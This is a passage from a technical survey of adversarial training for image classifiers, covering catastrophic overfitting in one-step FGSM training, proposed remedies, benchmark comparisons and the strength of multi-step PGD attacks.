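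A counting argument shows how discarding wrong models can limit the number of successful attacks. Suppose there are 1,024 candidate models, at least one of which is right on every permitted input, and the learner predicts by majority vote. Whenever an attack makes the vote wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates gave a wrong answer on that input, and the learner discards them. After ten successful attacks, only one candidate can be left, so an eleventh is impossible. For infinite collections of models, the corresponding limit is the Littlestone dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner that sees examples one at a time.

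With an imperfect oracle, the limit on successful attacks still holds, because it does not depend on how the attacker found them. But failing to find another attack no longer justifies stopping. If the attacker finds nothing more after three successes, up to 128 candidates remain, and their majority vote may be wrong on inputs that this attacker never tries. Similarly, when the loss under PGD approaches zero in adversarial training, the model may still be wrong on inputs that PGD does not generate.

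The other assumptions are also far from practice. The network may not be able to represent any model that is right on every permitted input. The Littlestone dimension is infinite even for rules as simple as "answer yes if the input exceeds a threshold", when the threshold can be any real number. Storing weights with finite precision makes the dimension finite, but still too large to be of much use. A network with 11 million 32-bit weights has at most 2 to the power of 352 million possible settings, so the bound allows up to 352 million successful attacks, and nobody could compute the majority vote.

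### Stability and the sign step

What a model learns from attacks on its training images may also fail to carry over to new images. Tian's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (2025), studies this problem through stability. A training procedure is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the loss of the resulting model on any input. The largest such change, averaged over the randomness in training, is an upper bound on the expected gap between training loss and test loss.

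Much of the earlier theory assumed that training solves the inner maximisation exactly. Tian notes that robust overfitting also occurs when both training and testing use a three-step PGD attack, which only approximates the maximum. In the thesis, Tian therefore treats the training attack and the evaluation attack as separate procedures, either of which may be weak. Tian also aims to fix faults in previous stability bounds, some of which do not shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

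Tian's bound depends on how expansive the attack is, roughly how far apart its altered images can end up when it runs on two slightly different models. PGD does badly on this measure because it uses only the sign of each gradient entry. If the entry for one pixel is 0.001 in one model and −0.001 in the other, PGD with a step size of 2 raises the pixel by 2 for the first model and lowers it by 2 for the second, a difference of 4. The models then train on different images, which can drive their weights further apart. A step proportional to the gradient would leave the two pixels 0.004 apart.

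PGD uses the sign of the gradient so that every step has the same length whatever the gradient's size, which Mądry and colleagues say simplifies the choice of step size. Some theoretical papers analyse attacks that use the gradient itself, so their results do not describe the version of PGD that most people run. Dropping the sign would not obviously fix poor expansiveness, since Tian finds it in a wide family of similar attacks.

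In a related experiment, Tian took models from different stages of adversarial training and used each to perturb the CIFAR-10 images. Tian then trained new networks from scratch on the perturbed images, using ordinary training. Their test error was 3.6% with images from epoch 80 and 27.7% with images from epoch 120, around the time that robust overfitting began. Neither the rise in error nor robust overfitting appeared on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Tian links the rise to perturbations that differ increasingly between neighbouring images, but does not know why adversarial training produces them.

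The evidence that the sign step causes this overfitting is suggestive at best. A large upper bound on the gap between training and test loss does not show that the gap must be large. Tian also builds on a stability theory for gradient descent that was developed for smooth losses, which ReLU networks do not have. Robey and colleagues attribute the same overfitting to cross-entropy. Their BETA results do not decide between the explanations, because BETA changes the objective and also replaces PGD's sign step with a general-purpose optimiser, such as Adam or RMSprop. A fair test would change one of these at a time and keep the number of attack steps equal.

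## Experiments with one-step training attacks

Training with one-step attacks avoids most of the computation of PGD training but risks catastrophic overfitting. In many one-step runs, the model gains robustness for several epochs and then loses nearly all of it within a fraction of an epoch, although it still withstands the one-step attack used in training. This collapse can happen with the same data, labels and perturbation budget that work well with PGD, so the likely cause is the one-step attack's weaker search for adversarial examples.

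### How one step can miss the peak

Suppose an attacker can change a single input by up to ε. The loss is 0.2 at the clean input, 2.0 at a change of 0.4ε and 0.1 at the full ε, and it varies linearly between these points. In a two-class model, these losses correspond to probabilities of 82%, 14% and 90% for the correct class. The model misclassifies the input for every change between about 0.11ε and 0.81ε.

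FGSM uses only the slope at the clean input. The loss rises there, so FGSM moves by the full ε, to a point where the loss is only 0.1. The resulting input is easier for the model than the clean one. The model learns almost nothing from training on it, and the clean input is counted as robust in an FGSM evaluation. An attack with steps of 0.1ε passes through losses of 0.65, 1.1 and 1.55 and reaches the peak at its fourth step. Even an attack with steps of 0.25ε, a common choice for PGD, eventually alternates between losses of about 1.3 and 1.7, and the model is wrong at both points.

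A model can also do well against FGSM by inferring the correct label from the attack. FGSM uses that label to compute its gradient, so the change it makes to the image can contain information about the label. Researchers call this label leaking, and one sign of it is higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that a network for CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) ended training with 39.4% accuracy on clean images, 47.4% under FGSM and 0% under PGD-10.

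### The collapse at close range

Training logs usually record robustness once per epoch, which makes its collapse look instantaneous. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches, about four times per epoch. Robustness collapsed at epochs 19 to 21 in three runs. The table compares the last checkpoint before the collapse with the next one.

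| Measure | Before | 100 batches later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between the training attack's direction and a PGD direction | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means that both attacks move the image in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. Pan used even more frequent checkpoints and found that most of the fall took only 75 batches.

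Accuracy under a PGD attack with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while PGD-10 was breaking the model. This is gradient masking, so a multi-step evaluation can also miss the collapse if it uses too few steps.

The cosine gave a short warning, dropping from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. Some images failed earlier than others. About 16% of those that the healthy model had classified robustly failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and the correct class had led by a smaller margin on these from the start. In a second, independently trained network, images failed in a partly similar order (a rank correlation of 0.48).

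### Explanations for the collapse

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the collapse to gradient misalignment. They measure the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. When this average is close to 1, the gradient keeps nearly the same direction throughout the box, so a one-step attack is almost as exact as it is on a linear model. Within one epoch of their CIFAR-10 run, the average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

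Andriushchenko and Flammarion then reproduced the collapse in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter turned into an edge detector, which amplifies pixel noise, and grew much larger than the other three. Setting that filter to zero brought alignment back from 0.08 to 0.71. The collapse therefore doesn't require a deep network, but they could not find filters with the same role in deep ones.

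*Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2023) examines training images whose loss falls when the attack takes its step, as in the one-dimensional example. Compared with before the collapse, when they were rare, these abnormal examples were 19 times as common at its onset and 66 times as common an epoch later. According to Lin and colleagues, a distorted decision boundary produces abnormal examples, and training on them distorts the boundary further. Leaving them out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Training on these examples therefore seems to speed up the collapse, but something else must start it.

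*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the collapse of models in one-step adversarial training to the attack's fixed step size. When a collapsed model was tested with FGSM steps of many sizes, its accuracy was high at a step of 6/255 but fell sharply at the much smaller step of 2/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the model handles the step sizes used in training but fails on others in the same direction.

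Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden response to a pattern that someone has planted in the training data. They argue that FGSM's changes contain a weak pattern for each class and that the collapsed model relies on these patterns. To test this, they penalised changes that resembled the average change for their class. At a budget of 16/255, a CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty finished with 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0% without it.

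That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalty may help just by making the attacks more varied. In the same experiments, the changes for different classes overlapped almost completely after the collapse, which is odd if the model uses them to identify the class. Zhao and colleagues respond that the trigger is only a small part of each change.

Pan looks at the weights instead of the attack. Many training procedures keep a running average of the weights. After each batch, the new average is 99.95% of the old average plus 0.05% of the current weights, so it lags about 2,000 batches behind. While the current weights collapsed, the averaged ones kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and ran new attacks at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost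 69% to 77% of its robust accuracy. Because the loss hardly changes, training does little to push the weights back, and Pan concludes that noise in training makes them drift into the collapsed region.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the trouble starts when a few pixels dominate the gradient. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, measure this with

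(Σ|gᵢ|)² / Σgᵢ²

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i. Four pixels with equal gradients give a value of 4. Gradients of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.64, so the gradient behaves as if it had fewer than two pixels. FGSM still moves all four by the full ε. The measure dropped sharply in their experiments when the collapse began.

### Where the explanations conflict

Several of these accounts describe different effects of the same distorted loss surface. If the loss rises and falls within the box, gradients point in different directions, some attacks lower the loss, and accuracy depends on the step size. The accounts disagree about what distorts the surface and where in the network the damage occurs.

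Lin and colleagues argue that training on abnormal examples actively pushes the model towards collapse, whereas Pan argues that training barely pushes the weights in any direction, so they drift randomly. But a nearly flat loss between two sets of weights doesn't rule out a small, steady push from one to the other. Pan also states that drift under plain FGSM has a persistent bias that eventually shifts the averaged weights too. The close-range measurements come from plain FGSM, so they do not establish that the drift is random.

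Zhao and colleagues found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and suggest that these form a separate pathway for attacked images. Pan took the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most and restored them to their healthy values. Accuracy under PGD-10 rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, far below the healthy network's 40.9%, which suggests that the damage is widespread. Both findings could hold if the large weights are scattered over many layers. Neither is evidence that deep networks have a single bad filter like the one in the four-filter network.

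The timing favours the gradient-based accounts. In one CIFAR-10 run, Teymourian and colleagues saw gradient alignment begin to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. The share of abnormal examples changed later. Misalignment is therefore a better warning than abnormal examples, but this result does not show what caused the misalignment.

### Random starts and larger noise

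The best-known remedy, FGSM-RS, starts from a random point in the box, takes a step of 1.25ε and clips the result. Its designers thought it helped by adding variety, since plain FGSM only produces examples at the corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD-10 training example to a corner. The resulting networks reached 50.6% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training.

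The researchers propose that random starts help by making the perturbation smaller. After clipping, the average perturbation is about as long as an FGSM step of 7/255, although the budget is 8/255. With early stopping, FGSM with a 7/255 step and no random start reached 45.4%, compared with 45.6% for FGSM-RS and 36.4% for FGSM with the full 8/255 step.

N-FGSM draws noise of up to 2ε per pixel, adds a step of ε and does not clip. If the noise and the step are roughly independent, the typical change is about 1.5ε, far larger than in FGSM-RS. N-FGSM still resists collapse better, so the total size of the change can't fully explain collapse.

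Teymourian and colleagues argue that variety in the training attacks matters. Their method, SORA, draws a random step size for each pixel, but this made little difference in their ablation. On PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of tissue, SORA reached 45.6% accuracy under PGD-10 with the random draws and 45.4% without them. Accuracy fell to 17.2% when they removed SORA's adaptive choice of overall step size.

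### Reused perturbations and regularisers

A one-step method can also reuse earlier attacks. *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues, introduced FGSM-PCO, which blends each image's adversarial example from the previous epoch with a new one. The weight on the old example equals the model's confidence in the correct class on the new example. If that confidence is 0.9, the new attack has probably failed, and 90% of the blend comes from the old one. A collapsed FGSM run recovered when Wang and colleagues switched it to this method. However, storing a perturbation for every image takes memory, and an old perturbation is only useful if it still works against the current model.

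Other remedies are regularisers. GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises gradients that change direction within the box. Training with it takes about three times as long as with FGSM because it differentiates through a gradient. AAER, from Lin and colleagues, penalises the number of abnormal examples and unusual shifts in the model's outputs on them. It takes 11.2 seconds per epoch, compared with 11.0 for FGSM-RS and 59.1 for PGD-10, but Lin and colleagues chose separate penalty strengths for each dataset and budget.

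Zhao and colleagues borrow their remedies from work on backdoors. One remedy penalises weights that are far from their layer's average size. With FGSM-RS at 16/255, it kept all three runs stable, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 15.7%. Another trains a collapsed model on clean images for one epoch before adversarial training resumes. This rescued all three FGSM-RS runs when that epoch updated all the weights, but none when it updated only some layers.

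### Adaptive steps

SORA shortens the attack step when the loss surface bends. It detects bending with PertAlign, the warning measure that fell before accuracy did. PertAlign is the cosine between g, the gradient at the random starting point, and g′, the gradient at the attacked image. FGSM training already computes g, and it can get g′ by extending the weight update's backward pass to the pixels, so PertAlign adds almost no computation.

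To choose the step size, SORA uses a close relative of PertAlign:

v = sign(g) · g′ / Σ|gᵢ|

The value v equals 1 if the gradient has not changed. SORA averages v over recent batches and sets the largest step for the next batch to 0.02/(1 − v), capped at 2ε. For a budget of ε = 8/255, the cap applies whenever v is above about 0.68. The largest step is about 10/255 at v = 0.5 and about 5/255 at v = 0. In the one-dimensional example, a shorter step would land nearer the peak.

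On CIFAR-10, SORA's step stayed at the cap almost throughout, so its adaptive part hardly mattered. On PathMNIST, SORA kept adjusting the step and finished with 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, while N-FGSM and AAER both had 1.9%. Its lead was much smaller on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, where it scored 18.6%, compared with 17.2% for AAER and 15.5% for N-FGSM. Each competing method used the same published configuration on every dataset. Teymourian and colleagues searched for better settings for these methods on PathMNIST, but found none that also worked well elsewhere.

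Mehouachi and Jabari keep the attack step within the perturbation budget but change how it is distributed across pixels. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount, while their method moves pixels with tiny gradients less when a few pixels dominate the gradient. Tian linked FGSM's sign step to robust overfitting, so replacing it might help with both collapse and robust overfitting. However, Mehouachi and Jabari saw robustness decline gradually in 200-epoch runs that never collapsed.

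### Resets to averaged weights

Pan's remedy replaces the current weights with their running average when accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. In runs that didn't collapse, this accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points, while every collapse began with a fall of at least 9.6. In one run, a threshold of 8 led to a final accuracy of 50.6% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average had also deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%.

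Pan's one-step method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without resets and in none of four runs with them, which averaged 50.5%. As Pan points out, four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset depends on a ten-step attack on held-out images, so a stronger attack does influence training, although Pan writes that no evaluation signal enters it.

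Resets did not fix plain FGSM training, which ended at 38.3%. By the time of the reset, its average was also losing robustness. Weight drift is therefore limited as a general explanation, since resets work only with a method that already keeps the average robust.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Each remedy looks good in its designers' experiments, which use their own schedules and networks. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) reimplements about twenty methods in one codebase to compare them fairly. Every method trains a ResNet-18 (or a close variant for Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes) for 100 epochs with a budget of 8/255, the same learning-rate schedule and no extra data. Each result is the average of three runs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack and training times for CIFAR-10.

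| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Minutes | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training with weight averaging | 50.5% | 117 | 26.9% | 19.8% |
| PGD training without it | 44.3% | 116 | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| NuAT (a regulariser on the model's outputs) | 50.1% | 49 | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| LIET (removes label information) | 50.0% | 43 | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| FGSM-PGI (reuses perturbations) | 49.9% | 44 | 26.3% | 19.6% |
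| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 32 | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| FGSM-RS | 43.1% | 32 | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 33 | 16.6% | 14.9% |

The best one-step methods come within half a point of PGD training on CIFAR-10 in well under half the time. The comparison's two authors also worked on LIET, but the result is more credible because FGSM-PGI, which comes from another group, does almost as well, and because the methods rank similarly under a second strong attack.

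Weight averaging alone adds 6.2 points to PGD training, with the same attack and almost the same training time. Pan and Yao state that they applied averaging to every method, but they do not explain why one PGD row lacks it. When both use averaging, LIET is slightly behind PGD training. LIET does better than the PGD row without averaging, but those rows differ in averaging as well as in the attack, so comparing them does not show that one-step attacks train better models. The leading one-step methods also use extra regularisers, which PGD training could probably use too.

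PGD evaluations still overstate the robustness of one-step methods. LIET reaches 56.0% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 54.2% for averaged PGD training, but the order reverses under AutoAttack. SSAT, which adjusts the size of its one-step perturbation, drops from 51.5% under 50-step PGD to 38.3% under AutoAttack.

NuAT's fall on the harder datasets shows how much the settings matter. Pan's own method includes a similar regulariser, and with that regulariser at the strength used for CIFAR-10, the method reached only 11.2% on CIFAR-100. Weakening this regulariser and strengthening a second one raised the result to 27.2%. If a method needs new settings for each dataset, the extra training runs needed to find them take away some of its speed advantage.

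### How choosing a checkpoint can hide a collapse

Plain FGSM scores 37.3% in the benchmark even though runs like this collapse, partly because Pan and Yao evaluate the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, which can come from before the collapse. Averaging the weights also helps. Pan found 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark's logs, and in seven of them the averaged weights did not collapse within the 100 epochs.

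Wang and colleagues report both the best and the last checkpoint for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, again at 8/255:

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 37.7% | 0% |
| GradAlign | 39.3% | 0% |
| FGSM-EP (perturbation from the previous epoch) | 45.7% | 25.2% |
| FGSM-PCO | 48.0% | 48.0% |
| PGD training | 48.8% | 48.2% |

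Checkpoint choice may also account for some of the contradictory results for FGSM-RS in the 2024 survey of adversarial training.

Keeping an early checkpoint is a legitimate way to use a one-step method, but it often gives up accuracy that further training would have added. It can also fail, as it did in Pan's two collapsed runs without resets, where the selected models had about 92% clean accuracy, 25% under 50-step PGD and 7.5% under AutoAttack. In one of those runs, accuracy on the held-out images stayed high until the end of training.

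Averages over runs can also hide a collapse. ELLE, a regulariser that encourages a locally linear loss, averages 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack in the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. With three runs, those figures fit two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%.

### Larger budgets

A one-step attack becomes less accurate as the perturbation budget grows. Lin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 at four budgets and tested the final weights, rather than an earlier checkpoint, against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

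| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 46.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| N-FGSM | 47.9% | 36.2% | 27.1% | 8.3% |
| GradAlign | 47.8% | 34.9% | 27.9% | 11.5% |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 48.3% | 36.5% | 28.2% | 13.0% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 45.3% | 33.0% | 24.3% | 11.2% |
| PGD, 10 steps (20 at 32/255) | 50.7% | 38.6% | 29.3% | 16.1% |

Random starts mostly just raise the perturbation size at which FGSM training fails. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS) worked up to 9/255, but FGSM-RS fell to 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Early stopping preserved some robustness at 16/255, but FGSM-RS still reached only 22.2%, compared with 30.7% for PGD-10. Two-step PGD training also collapsed at large perturbation sizes in their experiments, so adding a second step does not reliably prevent the failure.

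The results for GradAlign conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse even at 32/255, and Lin and colleagues' results agree. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GradAlign ended at 0% robust accuracy at 16/255, and Wang and colleagues saw the same at 8/255. Wang and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and kept the learning rate high for the first 100, while the two successful tests mainly used 30 epochs and a learning rate that rose and then fell. Training length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion also report runs of up to 200 epochs without a collapse. The learning rate and the strength of GradAlign's penalty remain possible causes.

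Experiments on the full ImageNet give conflicting results about random starts. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM-RS collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. Mehouachi and Jabari report the reverse, listing 0.1% for plain FGSM, 16.5% for FGSM-RS, 17.1% for N-FGSM and 19.8% for their own method. They took the first three figures from earlier work that started from pre-trained networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds because of the computation required, so the difference between their two methods may be due to chance.

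## Experiments with stronger multi-step training attacks

PGD training avoids most of the collapses that one-step attacks cause. Researchers can strengthen the attack by adding steps, tuning the step size, restarting from several random points or maximising a different loss. Extra steps and restarts make training slower, so they are worthwhile only if they improve robustness enough.

### What random restarts can show

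When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD up to 100,000 times on an image, the runs ended at similar losses. The loss levelled off within a few steps, yet the end points were about as far apart as random points in the box of allowed perturbations. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients.

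The similar losses suggest that one PGD run per image is nearly as good for training as the best of many, but even many runs could miss a narrow peak in the loss. If one starting point in a million led to a much higher loss, 100,000 starts would miss it about 90% of the time.

Models with similar average losses can also differ in robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the average loss rose similarly for two adversarially trained models under a 20-step attack. But the model trained with the larger budget classified many images correctly through all 20 steps, while the other model's failures were spread across the steps.

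*MemLoss* (2025) reports that extra steps and restarts barely lowered a trained model's robust accuracy, and treats this as evidence against gradient masking. It may only mean that this particular attack cannot lower accuracy any further. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020), one model had 71.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 60.6% under a stronger mixture of attacks. The gap is often much smaller. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), PGD with a fixed step size usually comes within 1% of a standard ensemble of attacks on ImageNet.

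### More steps and better step sizes

Gowal and colleagues varied the number of attack steps used in training a 28-layer network (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column shows results from training with 500,000 additional web images labelled by a separate classifier. Robust accuracy is measured against their stronger mixture of attacks, which combines parts of AutoAttack with a search aimed at each wrong class. The number of gradient computations is the number of attack steps plus one for the weight update.

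| Steps | Step size | Gradient computations per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 2 | 70.3% | 33.5% | 41.8% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 3 | 87.8% | 47.8% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 5 | 88.0% | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| 8 | 1.8/255 | 9 | 86.3% | 50.1% | 57.9% |
| 10 | 1.8/255 | 11 | 84.9% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| 16 | 1.8/255 | 17 | 85.9% | 51.3% | 58.9% |

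The second step adds 14 points of robust accuracy, while the next 14 steps together add less than 4 and increase computation nearly sixfold. Only the last three rows share a step size, and between 8 and 16 steps robust accuracy rises by 1.3 points.

Even that comparison is somewhat noisy. The 10-step figure averages ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, while each of the others comes from the better of two runs, chosen on held-out images. The half-point gain from 10 to 16 steps could be partly due to chance, although a gain of the same size appears with the extra images.

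Adding steps helps less once the attack can cross the whole box of allowed perturbations. From a random start, a pixel may have to move by as much as 2ε, which takes 12 steps of ε/6. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, used steps of that size and found little difference in final robustness between 10 and 40 steps. When they fixed the number of steps at 20 and varied the size, steps of ε/2 or ε/4 worked best and ε/8 worst. Twenty steps of ε/8 can cross the box only if nearly all of them move the pixel in the same direction.

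PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too short. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that, in ten-step evaluation attacks on tabular cybersecurity data, PGD was stronger than FGSM only at step sizes of 0.05 or more. A training attack described as "ten-step PGD" could therefore be weak if its steps are too short.

The benefit of extra steps also depends on the data. *TAET* (2025) trained on a long-tailed dataset, in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Going from 5 to 10 steps raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.8% to 31.2%. Each epoch took 54 seconds with 5 steps, 85 with 10, 208 with 30 and 270 with 40. *TAET* recommends 10 steps as a compromise, since robustness to FGSM and to a Carlini and Wagner attack peaked at 30. The Carlini and Wagner attack is a poor measure of robustness here, because the 10-step model had 60.2% accuracy under it, almost double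 its accuracy under AutoAttack.

None of these comparisons varies the number of restarts during training. Using two restarts would roughly double the attack's computation. Mądry and colleagues found similar losses across restarts, which suggests that keeping the result with the higher loss would add little.

### Changing the loss that the attack maximises

Gowal and colleagues also trained models with every combination of two training losses and three attack losses. In the table, "PGD" and "TRADES" refer only to the loss that the weights are trained to minimise.

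| Training loss | Attack maximises | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step margin attack | Accuracy under stronger mixture | Stronger mixture, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Cross-entropy | 84.9% | 53.9% | 50.8% | 58.4% |
| PGD | Distance from clean answer | 88.2% | 50.7% | 48.5% | 56.9% |
| PGD | Margin | 85.1% | 54.7% | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.0% | 54.2% | 52.8% | 59.0% |
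| TRADES | Distance from clean answer | 82.7% | 53.9% | 51.9% | 59.5% |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.6% | 54.5% | 51.3% | 57.8% |

PGD training with a margin attack ranks first under the margin evaluation but loses 5.9 points under the stronger mixture, or 6.4 with the extra images. The model trained on cross-entropy attacks loses only about 3 points. Gowal and colleagues interpret the larger drop as gradient masking.

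This seems to contradict Robey and colleagues, who argue that the attacker should maximise the margin, but their BETA algorithm searches separately for each wrong class and took nine times as many steps. A single margin search follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and a model may learn to block that one search path. Maximising the margin, though the right objective, can therefore do harm when the search is weak.

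The choice between the other two attack losses matters less under TRADES. Cross-entropy is 0.9 points better without extra images and 0.5 points worse with them.

Slightly increasing the perturbation budget used in training is a way to strengthen the attack that takes less compute. PGD training at 9.6/255 reached 51.8% accuracy against attacks at 8/255, one percentage point above the baseline, with no additional gradient computations. With the extra images, the gain was 0.4 points.

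### Weak attacks first, strong attacks later

Curriculum adversarial training starts with few attack steps and adds more as the model improves. Wang and colleagues object that the number of steps is a poor measure of strength, because the same number can nearly solve the search for one image and overshoot on another. They propose measuring how much the attack could still gain:

c(x′) = max_(z ∈ box) (z − x′) · g = ε Σ|gᵢ| − (x′ − x) · g

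Here x is the clean image, x′ is the attacked image, and g is the gradient of the loss at x′. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC), c, is the largest further increase in loss predicted from g anywhere in the box.

For example, two pixels might have a budget of 8 and gradients of 0.03 and −0.01. If the attack has raised the first pixel by 8 and the second by 4, then c = 8 × 0.04 − (0.24 − 0.04) = 0.12. The first pixel is already at its best value, +8. If the gradient stayed the same, moving the second from +4 to −8 would add 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 to the loss and reduce c to zero.

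Wang and colleagues sorted attacked CIFAR-10 images by this measure, c, and found that the model was less accurate on images with lower c. The measure also separated good training step sizes from bad ones, whereas their loss distributions were almost identical.

However, c is also zero wherever the gradient is zero, so an attack can appear to have succeeded on a masked model. A high value is more informative, and *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) uses it as a sign that PGD has failed to converge. The paper proves that, for a one-pixel input, if PGD's steps could together cover more than ε, a value above zero means that some of them point in opposite directions.

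Wang and colleagues found that PGD solved its search most easily early in training, and suspected that strong early attacks caused a kind of overfitting. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs improved final robustness. Their full method, dynamic training, stops the attack on each image once c falls below a threshold, which decreases from 0.5 at the start to zero at epoch 100. At epoch 50, for instance, the attack stops at 0.25. They compared the methods on a wide network for CIFAR-10:

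| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under Carlini and Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Curriculum training | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Dynamic training | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

Curriculum training gains 0.3 points under PGD but loses 4.5 under the other attack. Dynamic training gains 2.9 points under PGD and 0.5 under the other attack, so most of its improvement is specific to PGD. These results predate AutoAttack, and evaluating with it might shrink dynamic training's gain further.

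Wang and colleagues also prove that dynamic training converges, up to an error that grows with the remaining c. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave inside the box, which would allow only one local maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found many local maxima that were far apart.

Friendly adversarial training uses a simpler rule and stops the search soon after the model misclassifies the image. An image near the decision boundary may receive only one or two steps, while an image that the model keeps classifying correctly gets the full attack. The model therefore does not train on the worst versions of difficult images, but a real attacker may use those versions.

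Learnable strategies use a second model to choose the attack settings. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, LAS-AT, as adjusting the attack's strength for each image. Such a method can raise robustness by finding more damaging changes or by weakening the attack on difficult images, so a higher score alone does not show that the search improved. A fair test would also give ordinary PGD the computation that the second model uses.

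### Robust overfitting and hard examples

Multi-step training is prone to robust overfitting. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025), a ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs was most robust on test images at epoch 108. Robustness then fell, slightly at a perturbation budget of 2/255 and more at larger budgets.

Robey and colleagues blame the attack's objective for this decline and Tian suspects the sign step, but the training images may also contribute. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked the CIFAR-10 images by their average loss under attack during training, then trained separate networks on subsets of 10,000 images. PGD training caused robust overfitting on random images but not on the easiest ones. When networks were PGD-trained on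 the hardest images, test performance stayed close to guessing, even with longer training and other optimisers. Ordinary training on hard images worked much better.

A network trained on all the images fitted the easy ones first. Its robustness on test images fell later, as its loss on the hard ones decreased.

An attack makes hard images count for more in training. In a two-class model, an image's effect on the weights is roughly proportional to the probability given to the wrong class. Suppose an easy image has a score of 4 and a hard one has a score of 1, and the attack lowers both by 0.8. The wrong-class probability rises from 0.02 to 0.04 for the easy image, but from 0.27 to 0.45 for the hard one. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a linear model.

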